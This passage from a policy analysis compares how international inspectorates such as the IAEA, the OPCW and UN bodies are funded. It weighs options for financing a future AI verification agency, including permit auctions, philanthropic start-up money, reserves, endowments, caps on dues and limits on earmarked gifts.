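For example, suppose the regulator auctions a million permits at $300 each and raises $300 million. Two developers each plan a run that uses 100,000 units of computing. The one with strong safeguards has a risk multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80,000 permits and pays $24 million. The other has a multiplier of 1.5 and pays $45 million. The second developer could save up to $21 million by matching the first one's safeguards.

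The permit scheme would give developers a financial reason to work on safety, which none of the other charges does. But it would be a poor way to fund an inspectorate. If all developers improved their safeguards, they would need fewer permits, and the price might fall to $150. The inspectorate would then lose half its income because the policy had worked. If it also carried out the risk assessments, it would earn more by judging developers harshly, so one body should do the inspections and another the risk assessments.

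Christoph would use the auction money mainly to build up auditing and testing in countries that lack them. This suits an unpredictable income better than funding inspections would, because such work can slow down more easily in a bad year. He acknowledges that carbon markets took years to work properly. Regulators issued too many permits at first, and prices crashed. Developers might also split a large training run into pieces small enough to escape the rules.

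The United States and China would have to agree on a worldwide cap as well as a price. China could reasonably fear that richer American companies would outbid its own for permits and keep their lead. American companies would object to any cap that stopped them from using data centres they had already paid for. If each country ran its own auction, the cap might be easier to negotiate, but the money would go to national treasuries again.

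### Starting with private money

None of these charges could begin until governments agreed on them. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, proposed that foundations pay for a temporary body until then. They argued that governments regulate too slowly to keep up with AI, while foundations can decide quickly and accept more risk. A team of 50 to 60 experts would work for three years, at a total cost in the tens of millions of dollars, after which the UN could take over the institution.

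The experts would help governments write compatible laws, develop technical standards and test a licensing system for AI, but they would not carry out inspections. If the body cost $45 million and employed 60 experts, it could spend $250,000 a year on each, including travel and meetings, so the estimate is reasonable for that job.

Harris and Deb point to the American media owner Ted Turner, who promised the UN $1 billion in 1997. The United States was then withholding more than $1 billion in dues, and Turner originally meant to cover the debt. He instead created a foundation to support UN programmes, and UN officials helped oversee its spending. The gift brought in other donors but did not replace the missing dues.

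Harris and Deb's other example is the Gates Foundation, which gave the WHO $531 million in 2018 and 2019, more than any other funder except the United States. The money made the WHO more capable, but it also meant a private foundation provided around 9% of its budget. They accept that philanthropic money is never apolitical and that an AI institution would need checks on its funders. Deb worked for one potential funder, Omidyar Network, whose fund later supported the UN's scientific panel on AI.

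Foundations would struggle to pay for a full inspectorate. Harris and Deb estimated that American foundations gave AI programmes more than $300 million between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third would fund a body with an annual budget of $300 million for about four months. Foundations could more realistically pay to develop inspection methods that a treaty organisation could use when it opened. China might be wary of methods that American donors had paid for, unless its own experts helped design them.

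*An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter that an individual drafted with an AI model, asks Anthropic to give $1 billion to start a verification agency. The money would stay in escrow until a certain number of other contributors had joined, so Anthropic would not have to act alone. Companies would also have to contribute to be recognized as legitimate developers of advanced AI.

At $300 million a year, a billion dollars would run an inspectorate for three years and four months. The money would run out just as the agency was becoming established, and the agency would then need one of the other funding sources. The escrow condition is useful because it prevents one company from being the only founder, but it also lets the other companies delay the agency by refusing to join. Making contributions a condition of recognition would work only if governments or customers cared about that recognition.

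### What payers would have to reveal

The office that bills for an inspectorate does not need the sensitive information that the inspectors do. It could base charges on the UN scale, which uses national income and debt figures that reveal nothing about AI, or on total capital spending, which listed companies already publish. A charge on AI spending alone would show competitors how much a company was investing in AI, and charging for training-run permits might reveal when it was preparing a new model.

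Contributions based on a country's computing would be even more sensitive, because governments would have to count their military and intelligence data centres or agree to leave them out. Leaving them out would give governments a reason to classify civilian data centres as military. Electricity use or chip purchases might be rougher measures, though governments could hide those too.

*An IAEA for AI* suggests that chips could report how much computing a training run used without exposing the model or its data. Scher and colleagues consider such technology immature and warn that owners could get around it, for instance by not installing necessary updates, if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. Their draft would let inspectors see a company's training code and data under supervision, but not take any away. They acknowledge that verification might still leak sensitive information.

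The billing office could charge companies by broad bands of computing use instead of exact amounts. A company might pay $1 million, $5 million or $20 million, and anyone who saw the bill would learn only the company's band. Companies just below a boundary would have a reason to stay there, but the inspectorate could check them during its ordinary visits without telling the billing office what it found.

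## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The IAEA, the OPCW and the UN all ran short of cash in 2026. All three depend on annual dues from governments, and the United States' share of the dues is more than a fifth at each. The organisations that avoided shortages usually collected money before doing the work, or could withhold something the payer wanted. They also had less power over those who paid them.

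| Organisation | Source of money | Largest payer's share | Reserve | Sanction for non-payment | Growth rule | Under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Dues, plus gifts | 25% (US) | 15 days of spending | Loss of vote after about two years' arrears | Zero nominal growth in 2026 | Warned in June 2026 that cash would last until mid-August |
| OPCW | Dues, plus gifts | 22% (US) | €8 million, or five weeks | Loss of vote after about two years' arrears | Close to zero nominal growth | Ordered a pause in operations from December 2026 |
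| Test-ban commission | Dues | About 22% (US) | Separate fund for equipment | Loss of vote | Zero nominal growth for 2026–27 | About 16% of 2025 dues unpaid at year's end |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Dues | About 22% (US) | None in 2017, a voluntary fund since 2018 | Published list of debts | Budget follows past income | Staff contracts nearly lapsed in 2017 |
| UN regular budget | Dues | 22% (US) | $250 million, or under four weeks | Loss of vote after two years' arrears | Yearly negotiation | Nearly ran out of cash in 2026 |
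| Iraq inspections | 0.8% of oil sales | 100% (Iraq) | Large unspent surplus | UN took its share first | Rose with oil sales | Income continued for four years without inspections |
| WIPO | Fees for patents and trademarks | No dominant payer | 65 days of cash, plus investments | Application lapses | Rises with applications | Patent income fell about 3% in its worst recent year |
| Oil spill fund | Charge per tonne of oil | 17% (companies in India) | £19 million | Delayed compensation for governments | Members set the sum needed | Companies had paid 98% of dues by the end of 2025 |
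| Adaptation Fund | 2% of carbon credits | No dominant payer | None that could outlast the slump | Registry took its share first | Followed the credit price | Income collapsed with the price |

These organisations have faced four funding problems. Members can approve too small a budget, or approve enough money and then pay late or not at all. Donors can pay promptly but decide what their money is spent on. Income from a fee or levy can fall with the market it depends on. The IAEA has had the first three problems at the same time, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

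| Design | Problem it helps with | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexation | Small budget | Brings in no cash if members don't pay |
| Larger reserve | Late cash | Runs out if a large member never pays |
| Endowment | Late cash, and small budget if it is big enough | Very expensive |
| Lower maximum share | Late cash | Raises everyone else's bills |
| Multi-year pledges | Late cash and donor control | Legislatures can cancel them |
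| Withholding services | Late cash | Weakest against the largest payers |
| Minimum donors and maximum gifts | Donor control | Can shrink the project |
| Setting the budget before the rate | Market-driven income | Fails if the market disappears |

### A budget that is too small

The case for a tight budget is stronger than its critics usually admit. In a 2012 study that Findlay cites, the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory called zero real growth unsustainable for the IAEA, but declined to recommend a larger regular budget until the agency had finished reforms that might save money.

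The savings often came from spending the agency could postpone. Its laboratories outside Vienna became so outdated that they no longer met its own safety and security recommendations. For 2016 and 2017, the agency needed about €7 million to replace 200 to 250 old surveillance cameras but had no funding to do so. It spent roughly 0.6% of its budget on training staff, while many other UN bodies spent around 1%. None of these cuts would have stopped an inspection that year, which is probably why they were easy to make.

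Automatic indexation would raise the budget each year by the previous year's inflation unless members voted otherwise. At 3% inflation, an €83 million budget would reach €96.2 million in year five, and approved budgets over the five years would total €39 million more than under a freeze. Using past inflation would also avoid the forecasting error that hurt the IAEA in 2023, though the budget would always be a year behind prices.

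Indexation doesn't pay for additional work, so members could link part of the budget to the number of sites under inspection. If half the budget rose in proportion to the number of sites, a 20% increase in sites would raise the total by 10%. Members would then argue about what counts as a site, but they would not have to renegotiate the budget for each new one.

Indexation raises the amount members owe but doesn't ensure that they pay it. If a member owes 22% of an €83 million budget and pays nothing, the gap is €18.3 million. After five years of indexation, the same unpaid share leaves a gap of €21.2 million.

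Governments that pay the most tend to oppose automatic increases. The United States supported zero nominal growth at the OPCW for 2026 and 2027 in its *Statement at the One Hundred and Tenth Session of the Executive Council*. It is hard to tell whether that freeze caused the cut in chemical plant inspections for 2026. India argued in *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement to the same council, that the OPCW could have afforded the usual number of inspections without a budget increase. If India was right, the cut was a choice about priorities, and a larger budget might not have prevented it.

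### Cash that comes late or never

OPCW members had plenty of warning about their reserve, the working capital fund. In a budget decision (OPCW, 2021), they noted the organisation's reliance on the fund and encouraged everyone to draw on it less. They repeated the warning almost word for word in November 2025, a year before the fund was empty.

The OPCW's reserve fund was too small to cover a missed payment by the United States or China. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) put the US bill at €17.6 million and China's at €16.2 million. An €8 million reserve covers 45% of the US bill, or 24% of the two combined. If the United States paid nothing in 2026 and every other member paid on time, the OPCW's income would last until about 12 October and the reserve until about 17 November.

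A reserve of that size is therefore enough if the United States pays in October, as it often does with other bodies. If it never pays, the next year would start with an empty reserve, and the other members would have to pay 13% more just to refill it. Getting through a four-year presidential term without US money would take a reserve of about €70 million, or 85% of a year's budget.

An endowment could replace the missing income permanently, but it would require much larger sums. At a return of 4%, funding the OPCW's whole €83 million annual budget would take about €2.1 billion, and replacing only the US share would take €440 million. These figures assume that the OPCW spends the entire return, and both would double if it had to reinvest half to keep up with 2% inflation.

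If members built such a fund themselves through a 5% surcharge on their dues, it would take about 43 years to reach €440 million. The surcharge would raise €4 million a year, and the estimate assumes a 4% return. Findlay recommended that an IAEA endowment pay only for extraordinary needs, not normal operating costs. He expected potential donors to object that inspections were the responsibility of governments.

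A fund of €70 million is a more realistic compromise. In ordinary years it would earn €2.8 million for equipment, and in a crisis the OPCW could spend the capital. Members would have to agree in advance on when it could do so, or they might use the fund to avoid paying their dues.

### Spreading the bill

Members could instead lower the ceiling on each member's share of the dues, which would reduce the damage any one of them can do. The table shows the OPCW's 2026 dues under lower ceilings, with the difference divided among the other members in proportion to their current rates.

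| Maximum share | US bill | China's bill | Germany's bill | Increase for members below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (present rule) | €17.6m | €16.2m | €4.6m | none |
| 15% | €12.0m | €12.0m | €5.6m | 21% |
| 10% | €8.0m | €8.0m | €6.4m | 38% |

With a 10% ceiling, the present reserve could cover a full year without US money. Germany would pay about €1.8 million more, which it could afford. It would be harder to persuade more than 190 governments to accept a 38% increase so that the two largest economies could pay less. The increase would in effect insure these governments against a US default, but some might prefer to take the risk.

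*The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the main problem for development banks and aid agencies is dependence on a few governments, more than the conditions attached to their money. Assessed contributions create the same dependence. The United States and China together owe 42% of the OPCW's dues, although neither can attach conditions to them.

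A levy on companies, on top of government dues, would add payers but might not reduce the dependence on the United States. In the earlier example of a $300 million AI inspectorate, American companies would pay most of a levy on AI spending. A US government that withheld its own dues could also persuade Congress to suspend the levy.

### Promises that last longer than a year

Multi-year pledges help organisations plan and can attract other donors. In 2010 the United States announced $50 million for the IAEA's work on peaceful uses of nuclear technology and invited others to help reach $100 million over five years. According to Findlay, 13 countries and the European Commission had provided more than €60 million by about 2015. But he also describes a laboratory project that needed €20.6 million in gifts by June 2015 and had only €8.3 million a month later.

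The security of a pledge depends on the law behind it. In September 2025, the US State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) set out how the department planned to spend that year's money for international organisations. It records that Congress had provided $1,543 million, then cancelled $202 million of it. The administration had asked Congress to cancel another $521 million and was withholding that money. Almost half of the year's funding had therefore been cancelled or withheld less than three weeks before the fiscal year ended.

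A four-year US pledge to an inspectorate would face the same risk each year until the cash arrived. It would be better if each member paid a year ahead. The first payment would be twice the usual size, but after that the organisation would hold the next year's budget in advance. If a member stopped paying, the others would have a year to respond.

Other countries make their dues harder to cancel. Canada classes its dues to the OPCW and the test-ban commission as non-discretionary spending, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. Any government can do the same without changing a treaty. This would be most useful in the United States, where Congress approves the money every year, but Congress also seems least likely to give up that power.

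Some repairs cost much less than a reserve. For example, the UN's new refund rule protects its cash without raising any member's assessed rate. Under the old rule, the credits due to members at the start of 2026 were $300 million, about 9% of that year's budget, according to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025).

### Withholding services

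The threat of losing a vote is weak for most of the two years before the loss takes effect. Withholding services, which Curl proposed for an AI body, can work much sooner, and WIPO and the ITU already collect their fees this way.

An inspectorate has less to withhold from countries that don't pay. It mainly provides assurance about other countries, and it cannot publish its findings without non-payers being able to read them too. Refusing to inspect a country in arrears would reward any government that had something to hide. The inspectorate could withhold training, laboratory support or detailed data, but this would put the most pressure on countries that lacked their own.

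The OPCW could probably use such a threat to collect from some of the 32 members that were in arrears in November 2025. It would have little effect on the United States, which has its own laboratories and intelligence agencies. It would also be unfair to a poor country that couldn't pay, so the OPCW should offer a payment plan first.

An AI inspectorate might have a stronger version of this leverage, since even a rich government might want early warning of dangerous behaviour that inspectors found in another country's models. But if that behaviour could cause harm across borders, withholding the warning from one country would endanger others too. The inspectorate should withhold only benefits that a country can lose without putting other members at risk.

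### Donors that choose the work

Earmarked money fills a shortage quickly, and governments have come to prefer it. According to Development Initiatives' *Trends in ODA through multilateral organisations*, Germany earmarked 7% of its aid through international bodies in 2011 and 45% in 2021.

Researchers have found signs that earmarking makes these bodies work less well. Reinsberg (2023) argues that the structure of an organisation's funding is an overlooked influence on its performance. According to the summary in Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*, he and his colleagues found that organisations' internal processes tended to get worse as the earmarked share of their money rose. This is a correlation, and donors may earmark more when they already distrust an organisation. The research also mainly covers development bodies, which, unlike inspectorates, have many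 projects for donors to choose from.

For an inspectorate, the bigger worry is that funders will press it to change its findings. *Funding Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2021) gives an unusually clear example. In 2016 Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for UN programmes unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition it led in Yemen from a list of forces that had committed grave violations against children. Ban removed the coalition and said publicly that he had considered the children who would suffer if the programmes lost their funding.

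An office can rely heavily on voluntary contributions and still be outspoken. Daugirdas gives the example of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who criticises member states fairly often, although voluntary contributions provided 63% of the office's budget in 2019. The risk of silence is greater when a few donors provide nearly all the money, as at the UN's counter-terrorism office, where Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80% of the budget.

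Curl borrowed three of her proposed rules for an AI body: a minimum number of donors, a ceiling on each donor's share, and agreed limits on conditions. She also suggests that rules could specify which officials must approve each gift and require organisations to disclose earmarks and conditions.

Some offices at the WHO already try to avoid relying on one donor for their work on health standards. But the practice is informal, and outsiders cannot check it because the WHO does not publish the details of earmarks. Staff who negotiate gifts also have a reason to make exceptions, because they may lose the money if they object.

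A ceiling on each donor's share protects a project's independence but can shrink its budget. Suppose one government offers €6 million and three others offer €1 million each, for a total of €9 million. If no donor may provide more than 30%, the three smaller gifts must make up at least 70% of the budget. Unless the smaller donors give more, the project can spend only about €4.3 million, less than half of what it was offered, and the largest donor can give only about €1.3 million.

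That trade-off may be worthwhile for work that judges states but not for training or equipment. An inspectorate could apply the strict ceiling to investigations and a looser one to everything else. It would also need to limit each donor's share of its total voluntary income. Limits on individual projects would not have protected Ban, because Saudi Arabia threatened to stop funding programmes other than the one that produced the list.

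Daugirdas thought it too early to write detailed rules, because so little was known about existing practice. She warned that donors might move their demands into unwritten agreements. Organisations also compete for gifts, so one with strict rules could lose money to one with lax rules. This competition may be increasing, as OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* projects that contributions to development bodies will fall further if donors carry out their planned aid cuts.

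Earmarking can also leave an organisation with cash it cannot use for general spending. By March 2026 the OPCW had received €8.2 million for a trust fund to help Ukraine protect itself against chemical attacks and had spent €3.4 million of it, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The remaining €4.8 million would have covered three weeks of the organisation's general spending. The OPCW had good reason to keep the money for Ukraine, but donors could agree in advance to let it borrow such balances for a few months when dues are late. Ukraine would still bear some risk, because a loan against US dues can be safely repaid only if the United States eventually pays them.

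### Income that follows a market or a task

Charges on inspected states or companies are safest when what is being inspected will continue to exist. As the last declared chemical stockpiles disappeared, the OPCW's expected income from reimbursed inspections fell by 83%, from €1.48 million in 2023 (OPCW, 2022) to €0.25 million in 2026. Over the same period, members raised their assessed contributions from €69.9 million to €80.0 million.

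Setting the budget before the levy rate, as the oil spill fund does, protects against ordinary market swings but not against a collapse like the one in carbon credits. An inspectorate that relied on a levy would therefore need governments to promise to cover any shortfall.

Suppose a body with an €83 million budget gets half of its money from dues and half from a levy, and the levy's income falls by half. The body loses €20.8 million, a quarter of its budget. If governments have promised to make up the difference, their dues rise by 50% for that year. If Germany paid the same share of dues as it does at the OPCW, its bill would rise from about €2.4 million to €3.6 million.

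The guarantee is useful only if governments pay promptly, so the body would still need a reserve, which it could fill from the levy in good years. A surplus like the one the inspectors in Iraq built up would be valuable if members set a ceiling on it and agreed how to return the excess.

### Withholding as a way to hold organisations to account

All these protections make it harder for a government to stop paying, but governments have a serious argument for keeping that power. International organisations have no voters to answer to, and a member can be outvoted on the budget and still owe the largest share of it. About 30 members of the OPCW owe €800 a year each, and each has the same vote as the United States, which owes €17.6 million. Refusing to pay may be the only objection a large payer can make that the majority cannot overrule.

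Guaranteed income can also keep an organisation open after its work has stopped. The UN's inspection body for Iraq lasted four years after its final inspection, partly because nobody had to find new money for it. A government that had to approve its budget every year would probably have questioned sooner what it was doing.

Grossi, the IAEA's head, accepted part of this argument in August 2026 remarks reported by TASS, saying he did not find US withholding from the UN "illogical", though he still called dues an obligation. That explains why a government might withhold money, but doesn't show that withholding improves anything.

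Congress's 2026 funding bill contained a more careful version. According to Jewish Insider's *2026 State Dept. funding bill leverages U.S. funding to combat antisemitism*, the bill would hold back 10% of the US contribution to the UN or any of its agencies. To receive that 10%, the recipient would have to take credible steps against anti-Israel bias, tell donors when someone diverted or destroyed their money, and vet its staff for ties to terrorism. An earlier House draft would have ended all US funding for the UN's regular budget.

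Withholding a tenth of a 22% contribution cuts an agency's budget by 2.2%, or about eight days of spending. Most reserves could cover that, and the agency would know what it had to do to get the money. The conditions still matter, because a rule about bias could punish inspectors for an unwelcome finding, which a rule about reporting lost funds would not do.

The OPCW's funding shortage in 2026 is a poor example of accountability. The United States had largely got the frozen budget it asked for, yet it withheld most of its dues without publicly naming a reform that would lead it to pay, so the organisation had no stated demand to meet.

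Large payers could instead have more control when members approve the budget. For example, a budget might need support from members that together pay two-thirds of the dues. At the OPCW's rates, the United States could not block a budget alone, but it could with China. The United States, Japan and Germany could also block one, because together they owe almost 35% of the dues. In return, every member would give up any claim to withhold money after the vote.

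Developing countries would dislike this rule, and it would probably produce smaller budgets. But an inspectorate can plan much better with a small budget that members actually pay than with a larger one that may run out in October. The rule's main weakness is that a government willing to break its current obligation to pay might also break the new one.

### Whether Washington pays for what it values

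The State Department's 2025 plan divided limited funds among 28 organisations to which the United States still owed money. It offers a partial test of whether governments withhold money only from organisations they think worthless. If they did, a useful inspectorate would be at little risk of losing its funding.

| Organisation | US balance | Planned payment |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | $269.6m | none |
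| Food and Agriculture Organization | $117.6m | $78.2m |
| NATO | $81.9m | $81.9m |
| Organization of American States | $35.2m | $17.6m |
| IAEA | $33.3m | $33.3m |
| World Trade Organization | $28.5m | $28.5m |
| OPCW | $20.7m | $20.7m |
| 21 others | $51.2m | $51.2m |

The United States had already paid $327 million to the UN's regular budget and $83.4 million to the IAEA that year. It did not list any earlier payment to the OPCW.

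The plan covered the nuclear and chemical inspectors in full and gave the UN nothing more, which seems to support the idea that Washington pays for security. A shortage of money does not fully explain the difference, because the US State Department intended to carry $95.7 million into the next year. That would have paid everything still owed to the Food and Agriculture Organization and the Organization of American States, and left almost $39 million for the UN.

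But the plan paid 25 of the 28 organisations in full, including the International Copper Study Group and the International Seed Testing Association, and it's unlikely that Washington valued seed testing above the UN. The three exceptions had some of the largest balances, so cutting them saved the most money. NATO also had a large balance but was paid in full, which suggests that the administration did consider what it was paying for, at least when the amount was large.

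The ITU and the Universal Postal Union, which charge interest on late dues, were also among the 25. But so many organisations that don't charge interest were treated the same way that the plan provides little evidence that interest makes the United States pay.

By September 2026, a year later, the order of payment had changed. The United States paid enough that month to keep its UN vote but still owed most of its OPCW dues. The chemical inspectors were no less useful to it than before, but its vote at the OPCW was not yet at risk.
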